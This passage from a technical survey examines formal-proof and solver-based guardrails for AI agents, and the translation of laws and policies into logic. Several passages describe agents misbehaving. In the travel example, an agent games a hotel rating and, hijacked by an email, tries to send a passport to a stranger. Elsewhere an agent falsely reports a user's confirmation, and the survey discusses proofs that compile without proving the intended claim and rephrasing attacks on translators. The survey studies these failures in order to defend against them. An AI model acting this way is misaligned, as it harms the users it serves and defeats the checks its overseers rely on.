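The proof also assumes that if a step's conditions hold when the step begins, the model can do what the step requires. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. It is reasonable for finding flaws in a plan, and a later stage of the system checks a finished run for steps where the assumption failed. But it is a problem for a guardrail, which has to establish whether the model does what each step requires. A workflow with a step to obtain Ana's confirmation passes the check even if the model later skips the question and reports that she agreed. LeanGuard would check for the confirmation record when the agent tried to pay.

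## Requiring a proof for every action

LeanGuard computes each verdict itself, so it can enforce only rules that a program can decide. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, the agent never writes a proof. A proof-carrying action comes with a proof that it complies with the rules. This allows rules that a program can't decide, but the agent has to find the proof.

### From programs to requests

The idea comes from operating systems. An application sometimes needs to run code inside the operating system's kernel (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel), where a fault can crash the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the operating system publish a safety policy and that the application supply a formal proof that its code obeys the policy. The system checks the proof before running the code and doesn't have to monitor the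 code as it runs. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula described the same arrangement for any host that receives a program from a source it doesn't trust. The host needs no cryptography or outside authority, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who supplied it.

This reduces the recipient's task from proving to checking, according to *Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* (2010). But the proof has to be sent with the program, so its size matters. *Keel* (2026) mentions an earlier project that tried to attach proofs to eBPF programs and ended after the proofs turned out to be very large.

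Proofs can also accompany individual requests. *Theorem-Carrying Transactions* (2024) describes proof-carrying authentication, in which a server requires a proof that its access rules permit the request. Ciliberto and colleagues require such proofs for AI agents' tool calls, but each proof must also cover what the call might do. For example, it must show that a payment will keep the total within budget however the payment turns out.

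### The travel contract

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides therefore sign a formal contract with three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
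- Every booked hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A program called the Airlock runs the agent in a sandbox and controls all its tools. It also holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. When the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has arrived, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

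Formally, a state records whatever matters to the contract, such as the amount committed, the bookings and the ratings. The contract C is a condition that must hold in every state while the contract is active. Each tool has a model that lists every state that could arise during a call, including states produced by changes the tool doesn't cause, such as incoming mail. The agent can see only part of the state. For instance, it can see the task records but not the contents of the passport.

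When the agent requests a call, the Airlock writes down the statement that the agent has to prove. If v is what the agent sees, the statement is:

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s): (∃s′. Model(s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. Model(s, s′) → C(s′))

Here Model(s, s′) means that a call starting in s could pass through s′. The ∀ clause requires the contract to hold in every state the call could pass through. The ∃ clause excludes calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, a call with no listed outcomes would pass, because "every outcome complies" is true when there are no outcomes. Seriality prevents the same problem in standard deontic logic.

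The agent must prove that the call is safe in every state that looks the same to it, which amounts to proving that it knows, in the sense of the K operator, that the call is safe. Logics with this operator idealise the agent as knowing every logical consequence of what it knows. Here, a consequence counts only once the agent has written out its derivation.

Suppose the agent has booked the first night for 900 euros and wants to book the second for q euros. At each moment of the call, either the Airlock has not yet recorded the booking and the total is still 900, or it has and the total is 900 + q. Since 900 is within the budget, the agent only has to prove

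900 + q ≤ 2,000

and that the hotel has a high enough rating. With q = 1,200 the total could reach 2,100, so the statement is false and a sound checker will accept no proof of it. With q = 1,000 the total is at most 1,900, which Lean's arithmetic tactics can prove without help.

A narrower view would make the agent's task harder. If the agent saw only that it had committed at most 1,000 euros, its proof would have to hold for every total up to 1,000. It could still prove that the 1,000-euro booking complies, but it could not prove this for a booking of 1,100 euros, even though the 900 euros actually committed and the 1,100 add up to exactly 2,000.

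The paper also shows how the Airlock handles an agent with bad motives. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one, gets a 5, and asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5. Later, following instructions in an email, the agent tries to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock rejects that call too, because the address isn't the consulate's. Neither check depends on whether the agent is greedy or has been tricked.

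### What the extra freedom is worth

A simpler guardrail might cap each night at 600 euros, which also keeps three nights within 2,000. But it would reject a first night at 900 euros even if the other two cost 500 each, for a total of 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that requiring their statement to be true causes no such unnecessary rejections. Any guard that uses the same models and the same view, and never admits an unsafe call, admits only calls for which the statement is true.

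The travel contract doesn't need this generality. An ordinary program can add 900 and 1,000 and compare the result with the budget, and a guard like LeanGuard could do so without asking the agent for anything. Proofs become useful when nobody has found a test that a program can run. For example, a gatekeeper that admits only plain lists of refunds has to reject a script with a loop, but the agent might prove that this loop never refunds an order twice. Even then, Pérez-Acle's theorem implies that for any sound checker, some safe scripts have no proof that the checker would accept.

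An agent can also comply with the contract and still fail to finish its task. After the 1,000-euro booking, only 100 euros remain for the third night. If no suitable hotel is that cheap, the agent can't complete the bookings. The family gets the fee back but may still owe 1,900 euros for two hotel nights, even though all the agent's proofs were valid. To prevent this, the family would need another clause, such as one that reserves a realistic amount for each night not yet booked.

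### While the agent looks for a proof

Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change before the agent has one. While it waits for a proof, the Airlock therefore repeatedly runs a control routine that reads the current state and then waits, corrects something or closes the contract. Each request specifies the view its proof is based on and the number of control steps the proof allows for. The proof must cover every state those steps could lead to, and it authorizes only one call. Allowing for more steps gives the agent more time, but the proof must then cover more states.

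Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that rents cloud computers. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, h the longest time it takes to stop them, and B the budget. The contract requires

b + r·h ≤ B

so that there is always enough money left to shut everything down. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 20 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The bill may then rise to 900 euros. If the bill is 850 and the agent wants to start jobs that would double the rate, it can't prove that the call complies, because 850 + 40 × 5 = 1,050. Before the control routine waits for another two minutes, it checks that 850 + 20 × (2 + 5) is at most 1,000. Here the sum is 990, so it can wait. If the sum were too high, the routine would stop the jobs itself.

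This lets the Airlock act when the agent doesn't, which the guards discussed so far cannot do. The shop could write a control routine that erases Ana's address after unlawful processing, so fulfilling the duty would no longer depend on the agent proposing the erasure. But the routine can respond only to conditions that a program can test, and somebody has to prove in advance that its actions comply with the contract.

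### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem states that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. It has four conditions:

1. The checker accepts a proof only if the statement is true under the axioms of its logic.
2. The tool models include every state that can arise while a tool or the control routine runs.
3. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that complies, and from a compliant state it passes only through compliant ones.
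4. The Airlock works as specified. In particular, the call that runs is the one in the proved statement, it runs only once, and it starts within the allowed number of control steps.

The proof is by induction over everything the Airlock runs. By condition 3, the contract holds at the start, and if it holds when the control routine next runs, it continues to hold. If it holds when a tool call begins, then the Airlock has checked a proof about that call (condition 4). The proved statement is true (condition 1), so every state in the model complies. The call passes only through those states (condition 2), so the contract still holds when the call ends. This argument does not depend on how the agent reasons or what it wants.

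The theorem also matters when clauses contradict each other. If no state could satisfy C, the Airlock's statement would be true of every call, because it covers only compliant states and there would be none. Condition 3 prevents this explosion, since a contract that no state satisfies can never start. Other conflicts arise only after certain events. Suppose one clause forbids the shop to hold unlawfully processed addresses and another requires it to keep any address that a court asks for. If the models allow for such a court order, nobody can prove that the control routine preserves the contract, so the shop learns of the conflict before any agent starts work. The conflict stays hidden if nobody thought to model court orders, and Nitpick would miss it too.

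### Three links between the proof and the world

The theorem is about states, which are descriptions, but the family cares about the money that leaves its account. Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two through coverage, fidelity and adequacy.

Coverage is condition 2 of the theorem. Suppose the connection drops during the 1,000-euro booking, and the tool retries and records a second commitment of 1,000 euros. If the model allows for at most one new commitment per call, the agent's proof is valid but the total reaches 2,900 euros. In the paper's design, a retry reuses the original payment's identifier, so the payment provider treats the two as a single payment.

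Fidelity means that the state continues to describe the world correctly. For payments, the Airlock records each spending limit before it asks the provider to issue a payment instruction, and it never removes the entry. For every payment we then have

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ limit recorded

and adding these up shows that the family pays no more than the recorded total. This holds only if the provider respects its limits. If it lets merchants exceed them by 5%, the Airlock has to record 1,050 euros for a limit of 1,000. Hotel bookings are less certain, because an authentic confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may since have cancelled the room.

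Adequacy means that a compliant state guarantees the protection that the parties want. For the budget, this follows by arithmetic once somebody has defined the protection as "the family pays at most 2,000 euros". The arithmetic doesn't show that this definition captures what the family wants. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit matching dates, and the agent could then prove that a useless trip meets every clause. A contract can also satisfy both parties but harm others, for example by helping two sellers keep prices high.

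The guarantees hold for any agent only if the agent also has no way to act except through the Airlock. If it had its own password for the payment account, it could spend money without a proof. Isolating the agent lets engineers examine coverage and fidelity once for each tool, without knowing which agent will use it. They can also package a tool with its model and proofs and reuse the package in other contracts, if the tools don't interfere with each other. For each remaining assumption, the parties record whether somebody has proved it, who is responsible for it, what reduces the risk, or that they accept the risk.

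### When a model's verdict counts as fact

No formula determines whether a hotel is suitable for a family. The parties can instead appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. In the travel contract, the expert rates each hotel from photos and reviews. When the agent books the Hotel Aurora, it proves only that the record contains a rating of 8. Nobody has broken the contract if the hotel turns out to be unsuitable, for example because it has a nightclub under the bedrooms.

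This brings back some of the weakness the proof was supposed to remove. The expert sees text and pictures that the hotel may have supplied, and a hotel can write its description to get a favorable verdict. Because the Airlock keeps the first verdict, the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one, but a mistaken verdict also stays on record. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing an expert on borderline and adversarial cases before signing, specifying what evidence it receives, and stating when new evidence justifies asking it again. The clauses that need no judgment still hold if the expert is wrong, so a manipulated rating could put the family in a bad hotel but couldn't raise the budget or send the passport to a stranger.

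Keeping such verdicts visibly separate from facts that a tool has looked up would help. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) does this for answers to questions about data. It gives each piece of evidence one of four grades, from "verified" to "speculative", and no conclusion can have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Only tool results can support a "verified" answer. A contract could use such grades to require looked-up facts for payments while accepting a model's verdict about hotels.

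### Whether agents can find the proofs

Ciliberto and colleagues prove their results and have checked them in Lean, but they don't report any tests with agents. It is still unknown how often agents find the proofs in time, what resources this takes and how many tasks they complete. They want any evaluation to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that blocks every action commits no violations but completes no tasks. The same problem made LeanGuard's DTap results hard to interpret.

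Ren tested a related but easier task. A language model had to answer 120 numerical questions about tables and prove each answer in Lean from the values that its tools returned. With formal versions of the questions prepared in advance, it got all 120 right, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs got 114. In another test, Ren altered the tables to contradict what the models remembered. Answers with proofs always followed the table, but without proofs, one of the two models followed it only 80–90% of the time. So current models can prove simple facts about records, which is much of what a booking requires. None of these proofs had to cover hidden information or several possible outcomes.

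Models can also find much harder proofs, but at a higher cost. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 proof tasks from software projects. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 with an ordinary coding tool and all 100 with Lwin's framework, which cost 62 dollars in total. Claude Opus 5 solved all 672 problems in a collection from a mathematics competition, at an average of 4.72 dollars each. Most proofs about budgets should be far easier than these, and standard tactics could find them almost for free. Still, every tool call needs a proof, including one that only downloads email. Sixty cents per proof is acceptable for a hotel booking, but at that rate an agent that makes a hundred small calls to get a 20-euro refund would spend 60 dollars on proofs. Lwin's agents could also make several attempts, while an agent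 booking a hotel may have to finish its proof before the price changes.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol

Rashie describes a similar-looking system for finance, the Lean-Agent Protocol. Before the agent starts work, compliance officers write their rules in English. Aristotle, an AI theorem prover made by Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean, and the system stores them once they compile. When the agent proposes a trade, the system intercepts it, forms the conjecture that the trade satisfies the rules, and lets it through only if Lean proves the conjecture.

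Rashie claims this design offers "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency". The speed claim rests on the Cedar tests, which timed an ordinary computation. Rashie has the Lean kernel attempt the proof at run time, but a kernel only checks proofs, so the estimate omits the time needed to find them. The paper reports no evaluation. Its roadmap begins with a trial in which the system would judge trades already made, so the firm could compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers.

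The claim of certainty depends on a false step, from "the translation compiles" to "the translation captures the policy". Rashie's example of a rule is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." This has at least three readings:

- No single trade may exceed 10% of the capital available in the morning.
- No single trade may exceed 10% of the capital still available.
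- All of the day's trades together may not exceed 10% of the morning's capital.

Suppose the firm started the day with 10 million dollars, has spent 4 million, and the agent proposes a trade of 800,000. The trade complies with the first reading, whose limit is 1 million, and breaks the other two. All three readings compile, because the compiler catches malformed definitions and faulty proofs but can't check whether a definition matches what the compliance officer meant. Rashie later concedes that the translation is the system's main weakness, which is hard to reconcile with certainty.

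Rashie calls the stored rules axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and without checking that they are consistent with each other. If two translated rules contradict each other, Lean can prove that any trade is allowed. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by writing clauses as definitions, which add no assumptions to the logic. Rashie also runs the checker and the agent's tools in a sandbox, so that even a corrupted translation can't do damage outside it. But the system is meant to send approved trades to a real market, so the sandbox wouldn't contain a wrongly approved trade.

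### Letting a solver decide

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called executable proof-constrained actions, which requires the agent to express each action as a logical formula but not to supply a separate proof. An SMT solver then determines whether the action is compatible with fixed safety rules, and the system blocks it if not. The researchers tested the system on a financial transfer that an agent tries to split into innocent-looking steps and on a twelve-round attempt to leak company data. No attack succeeded. The transfer tests also produced no false alarms, and the solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds.

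This arrangement is better for simple rules. A solver can settle the 1,000-euro booking instantly, and an agent's legitimate request isn't refused for lack of a proof. However, the shop can only use rules the solver can decide, and it has to trust the solver. The formal model of Wu and colleagues also gives each action exactly one outcome. If a hotel may add an unknown fee, a booking might stay within the budget but isn't certain to. A solver can handle this too, but only if somebody asks it whether any possible fee would push the total over the budget.

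Wu and colleagues object that proof-carrying code adds work and can't guarantee that a model's proof matches what the system actually executes. This objection is weak against Proof-Carrying Contracts, because the Airlock writes the statement to be proved about the exact call it is about to run. The real tool may still behave differently from its formal model, but the solver has the same problem because it also works from a formal description of the action.

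The two approaches can work together. *Keel* cites systems for eBPF programs in which an SMT solver finds the proof on the untrusted side, much as Sledgehammer's solvers do for Isabelle. Keel itself uses proofs for safe programs that the operating system's normal analysis fails to recognize as safe. The shop could likewise use a fast, verified procedure to decide routine refunds and require a proof from the agent only when that procedure can't establish that an action is safe.

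### What to trust in the checker

The original work on proof-carrying code assumed that both the checker and its rules of logic were correct. *Keel* reduces these assumptions by proving its rules in Lean and running them through a verified checker. For an agent's proofs in Lean, the kernel has to be correct, and the guardrail also has to control which axioms a proof may use and exactly which statement it proves.

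Successful compilation doesn't settle either of these. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, says compilation alone is often an unsuitable check for proofs written by AI, because Lean is flexible enough for a file to compile without proving the intended statement. Both AXLE's stricter check and Lwin's framework permit only three axioms, all standard in Lean and routinely used by mathematicians. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another lets users treat related objects as the same, and the last lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection.

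A proof can fail this test even if the agent did not cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 tasks with Lwin's framework, but only 88 of its proofs met the strict standard. A proof can fall short because its project already contains unproved lemmas, or results that somebody established by running a program. Whoever supplies a contract's tools should therefore audit the supporting library before an agent relies on it.

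Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the Airlock control the statement by building it directly in the kernel's own language from the agreed definitions and the recorded view. Nothing the agent submits can then change the statement's meaning. AXLE's stricter check also compares statements, but it relies on everything already loaded into Lean having gone through the kernel in the normal way. Relying on this makes the check fast and is reasonable for mathematicians who use AI as a helper. A guardrail for an agent that may be hijacked should instead follow the Lean developers' procedure for high-risk cases.

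Independent checkers reduce the remaining risk. If the Airlock requires several checkers to accept the same proof of the same statement, the result is sound as long as one of them is. Lean has an option for this from version 4.35. Ramana Kumar's combined exploit of two checkers showed that this protection can fail, but checkers are less likely to fail together if different people wrote them from different designs. Rocq also has a checker that its developers have proved correct in Rocq itself, under stated assumptions about the underlying logic. To use it for a contract written in Lean, somebody would first have to translate the statement into Rocq and show that the translation means the same.

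Proof checkers, however many are used, can't reveal a mismatch between the proved statement and the running system. *PerMIT* (2026) notes this limitation of its own Lean proofs, which show that attackers can't corrupt an agent's stored memory in certain ways.

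## Putting written rules into logic: evidence from law and policy

A proved statement can also differ from the written rule it is meant to represent. A kernel can't detect this because it never receives the written rule. Researchers have been translating laws into logic since at least 1986, when a group wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Work since then gives some idea of how much effort a translation takes and where it goes wrong.

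### Laws that people encoded by hand

Catala is a programming language for statutes, which typically give a general rule and then add exceptions. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain how Catala represents this structure. Each rule has a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces the general one. If two or more apply, Catala reports a conflict. If none applies, the general result stands when the condition holds, and Catala reports a gap when it does not.

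Suppose the shop refunds the full price of anything returned within 30 days, with two exceptions: opened software gets no refund, and faulty goods get a full refund. If Ana returns software that is both opened and faulty, Catala reports a conflict. An ordinary program with a chain of "if … else if" would apply whichever exception the programmer wrote first, without flagging that the policy leaves the case unresolved.

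Formalizing law has already been useful in practice. According to Heydari and Leowald, work with Catala uncovered a bug in the software that France's family benefits office uses to calculate payments. The software departed from the legislature's intent on some fine distinctions that became visible only when people formalized the law.

The second case is closer to an agent's actions. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, encoded three sentences of the German rules on overtaking. A driver who moves to the left lane must not endanger anyone following, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. Each sentence took one line of temporal logic. Most of the work was defining the terms. "Endangered" and "obstructed" both became "doesn't keep a safe distance",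 and the law doesn't specify that distance. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff note in an earlier paper that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic doesn't define it clearly either.

German commentaries do supply a test, which is that the car behind must be able to stop if the car in front brakes without warning. Rizaldi and colleagues turned this into arithmetic. In the simplest case, where both cars brake equally hard, the gap must be larger than

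v·δ + v²/(2a) − u²/(2a)

where v is the speed of the car behind, δ its driver's reaction time, u the speed of the car in front, and a the braking rate. In their example, δ is 1 second and a is 8 m/s². Two cars that both drive at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) need 16.7 metres between them. If the car in front drives at only 11.1 m/s, they need 26.4 metres. The general version distinguishes five cases, and Isabelle checked a proof that the resulting program gives the right answer in all of them. On a wet road, somebody would have to supply a lower braking rate.

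This took computer scientists and legal scholars a paper of their own, on top of two earlier ones, for part of one paragraph of the traffic code. They then ran the monitor on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre from an existing controller for self-driving cars. The run passed every rule except the one about returning as soon as possible, which they had written as

G (merging ⟷ safe-to-return)

The car merged only when it was safe, but not at every moment when it was safe. This failure may reflect a problem with the formula more than a slow controller. "Merging" is defined as the moment when the car starts to move back, so the formula also requires the car to start merging at every later moment when there is still room, even if it is already halfway into the right lane. A sensible driver would break this rule too. The verified checker could not have revealed this problem. Rizaldi and colleagues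 suggest a logic with explicit durations, which could allow the car some time to react. Their monitor was a demonstration, and for the example they replaced exact real numbers with a computer's rounded ones.

The third case concerns court decisions. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, with the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld, used LogiKEy to reconstruct disputes about who owns an animal. In the best known, *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson because a rule that grants ownership only on capture is clear and prevents quarrels, while a dissenting judge wanted to reward the hunter's effort. The reconstruction represents the judges' reasons as values and their rulings as preferences between those values. People must enter these preferences, and Isabelle can then derive the ruling from the facts. This makes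 explicit what the judges disagreed about. No court relied on the reconstruction, which was a research exercise.

Encoding is slow even without proofs. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) cite anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They also report that when three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic, no two of their rules were identical, and only about 3% had the same meaning. When the coders first agreed on a vocabulary, the share with the same meaning rose to between 26% and 53%. This disagreement is a reason for caution when measuring a language model against a single "correct" encoding.

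### What a real law asks of the logic

Lawniczak (2025), working with Benzmüller, read through the EU's AI Act to find out which kinds of modality a formal version would need. The results are in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*. They tried only some of these in Isabelle:

| What the Act contains | Example | Result in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, permissions, prohibitions | Article 5 bans certain AI practices | Worked |
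| Contrary-to-duty obligations | A provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Worked with Carmo and Jones's logic |
| Duties of particular agents | Providers must have a quality management system | Nitpick found no model, or only models with one or two worlds |
| Beliefs | A provider must act if it has "reason to consider" a system non-compliant | Not tried |
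| Time | Importers must check a system before placing it on the market | Not tried |
| Exceptions | Police may sometimes use real-time biometric identification | Not tried |
| Vague terms | The exception applies only where "strictly necessary" | Not tried |

These often occur together. For example, when an authority concludes that a body it approved no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. This rule combines one party's belief, another party's breach, a change over time and a duty on the first party. A shop's refund policy is much simpler, but the shop also has to obey laws of this kind.

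The experiments contain two mistranslations that neither Isabelle nor the tests detected. To fit the pattern of Chisholm's paradox, Lawniczak needed a sentence about providers whose systems comply, and wrote that these providers "must not take any corrective actions". The Act contains no such ban, so a provider that recalls a compliant system as a precaution would break the formal rules without breaking the law. In a footnote, Lawniczak thanks someone for pointing out that "need not" might be better. The Isabelle file for the example has a similar rule that providers of compliant systems ought not to inform the authorities. Nitpick found the rules consistent, and the provers derived the expected duties.

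The other discrepancy concerns Article 5. The formal version prohibits social scoring only if a public authority uses the system or someone uses it on the authority's behalf. The article has no such limit, so nobody could prove from the formal version that a private company's scoring system is banned. The formal version also leaves out systems that exploit people's social or economic situation. Both differences match the European Commission's 2021 proposal, so the encoding seems to have followed that draft and not been updated when the text changed. Here too the tests gave the expected results. Sledgehammer proved that an example system was prohibited, and Nitpick found a counterexample when some facts were missing. But the people who wrote the tests had the same rules in mind as the people who wrote the encoding, so the tests did not reveal either difference.

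### Translation by language models

The alternative to slow manual encoding is autoformalization, in which a language model translates the text into logic. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) defines autoformalization relative to a standard for when the text and the formula mean the same thing. The paper separates this standard from the check that a computer runs, which only approximates it. Much of the disagreement about success rates arises because researchers chose different checks.

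Horner and colleagues tested how well OpenAI and DeepSeek models could turn the complaint-handling rules of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into logic. They split the text into 22 snippets and compared the models' rules with an expert encoding of 52 rules. In one of the best results, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on other parts of the Code wrote 45 rules, 36 of which matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, giving a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. OpenAI's o3, without fine-tuning, also matched 36 but wrote 57 rules, so its precision was 63%.

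These scores are somewhat too low, because some of the unmatched rules were correct readings that the experts had left out, and others split one expert rule into several. The models also labelled every duty, permission and prohibition correctly in the final experiments. But some of the errors would be serious in a guardrail. Under one clause, a supplier "must only" close a complaint with the customer's consent or after certain other steps. A model translated this into four permissions, including one to close the complaint with consent, but omitted the ban on closing it otherwise. A guardrail that permits whatever isn't forbidden would then let the agent close any complaint.

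The models also used different names for the same thing in different snippets, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". When one clause depended on compliance with another, they created a suitable condition in the first but never used it in the second. Nothing could then make the condition true, so the permission never applied, even though the rule was well formed and consistent. Finally, exceptions depend on a ranking that decides which rule takes priority in a conflict, but the study left this ranking out because it rarely came up in the text.

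Those models are old by now. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested much newer ones on US tax forms. A form consists of cells, and the official instructions explain how to calculate each one. The system gives every cell its own function and asks a model to write it. The result was a Lean program of more than 10,000 lines. The system then runs the program on a few sample returns, compares every cell with the correct value, and has the model rewrite the functions that were wrong. For the final test, Han and colleagues used returns that accountants had written independently. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns with no mistakes:

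| Model | Model calculates the return itself, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, model debugs it as a whole | Program, repaired cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |

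Han and colleagues emphasize the rise from 66% to 100%, but most of it came from having GPT-6 write a program instead of calculating directly, since its first program already reached 95%. Cell-by-cell repair helped GPT-5.5 greatly, but the Claude models and Kimi did better when they debugged the program in their own way. The comparison with direct calculation is also inexact because the two methods may not have been tested on the same returns. The percentages for direct calculation all fit a total of 50 returns, while those for the programs fit 40.

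A program can score 100% and still not match the law. The sample returns used for repair ran only 44% of the program's branches. The test returns ran about 73%, so an error in the rest would not have affected the score. Han and colleagues therefore ran a stronger check on a sample of 50 cells. They asked Claude Code either to prove that Opus 5.5's function always agrees with a reference program or to find an input where the two differ. It proved agreement for 43 cells and found a difference for seven. Opus's function was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000. So 12% of the sampled functions were wrong for at least one input, although Opus's repaired programs got at most 2.4% of cell values wrong on the test returns.

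Tax forms are also an unusually favourable case, because officials have already turned the statute into step-by-step instructions for ordinary people and the correct value of every cell is available for comparison. The savings could still be large, since the US government's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build.

### What "99% soundness" measures

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and reported soundness above 99%. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the details.

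A language model translates the policy into rules for an SMT solver, and people can then inspect and correct the rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. The solver compares the three translations and, if they agree, checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

In the paper's example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which are cheaper than cash, but then the discount is at most 25%. Visitors also pay 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly replies that this isn't enough. The solver found that a visitor who buys 15 credits pays less than $35.40 in total, even with the smaller discount. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted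 the chatbot's reply, which would be right if credits weren't allowed, because the visit costs $35.75 without them.

In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word for something weaker, namely one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. A system that approves nothing would score 100%. The table shows their results on 1,689 statements from a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic, of which 1,131 were valid:

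| Method | "Soundness" | Wrong approvals | Valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 99.4% | 10 of 179 | 14.9% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 99.2% | 14 of 205 | 16.9% |
| One translation | 98.4% | 27 of 344 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 35 of 435 | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 of 671 | 55.0% |

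On its strictest setting, the service failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid statements, or 85%. About one in eighteen of the statements it approved was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. So an approval from the service is only slightly more reliable than one from a language model, and most of the gain in "soundness" comes from approving far fewer statements.

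For a guardrail, the most relevant number is probably the share of invalid statements wrongly approved, which was 1.8% for the service and 8.8% for Sonnet with extended thinking. This is a real improvement, but a hijacked agent that can rephrase its claim many times may eventually find a wording that all three translators misread in the same way. And if the shop applied the same check to refunds, it would have to send most legitimate ones to a person. An and colleagues designed the service to be cautious, and when it can't approve an answer, it returns useful feedback, such as a case in which the answer would be false.

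### A rule that compiles and means something else

Suppose the shop's policy contains the sentence "The shop must refund a returned item unless the customer has worn it." For every returned item x, the correct formula is

¬Worn(x) → MustRefund(x)

A model that reads "unless" as "only if" writes

MustRefund(x) → ¬Worn(x)

Lean accepts both, and Nitpick finds a model of each. They give different answers, however:

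| Returned item | Correct formula | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's unworn shoes | The shop must refund them | No answer |
| Ben's worn boots | No answer | The shop has no duty to refund them |

Under the misreading, Ana can never prove that the shop owes her a refund. If another rule requires the shop to refund all faulty goods, the misread rule will contradict it as soon as somebody returns worn boots with a faulty sole. As with the fraud rules, the usual consistency test would miss this contradiction.

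Test cases can catch the mistake, but only if somebody picks the right ones. If the lawyer asks whether the shop must refund worn boots, neither formula lets the prover derive a duty, so the test passes with either. She also has to ask about unworn shoes. Amazon's service can help because its solver generates cases from the formal rules. It could show her an unworn pair that the shop needn't refund, and she would presumably object.

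Back-translation can miss errors. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried a version of it on two Texas statutory codes. A model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into English and formalizes the result again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. Suppose the model misreads "unless" in the first step but makes no mistakes after that. It translates the wrong formula into "The shop must refund a returned item only if the customer has not worn it", then formalizes that sentence correctly and gets the wrong formula again, so the check passes. A lawyer who compares the new sentence with the original would have a better chance of noticing the change. Equivalence is still some evidence that the formalization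 is correct, because many errors would make the two formulas differ.

Comparing independent translations works well here if the translators make different mistakes. Suppose two models write the correct formula and a third writes the misreading. A solver can show that the two formulas aren't equivalent and return a case where they differ, an unworn item with no duty to refund. The lawyer can then decide about that item without reading any logic. If all three models misread the sentence in the same way, the comparison finds nothing. Amazon's service makes this comparison for the chatbot's answers but relies on inspection and tests for the policy itself.

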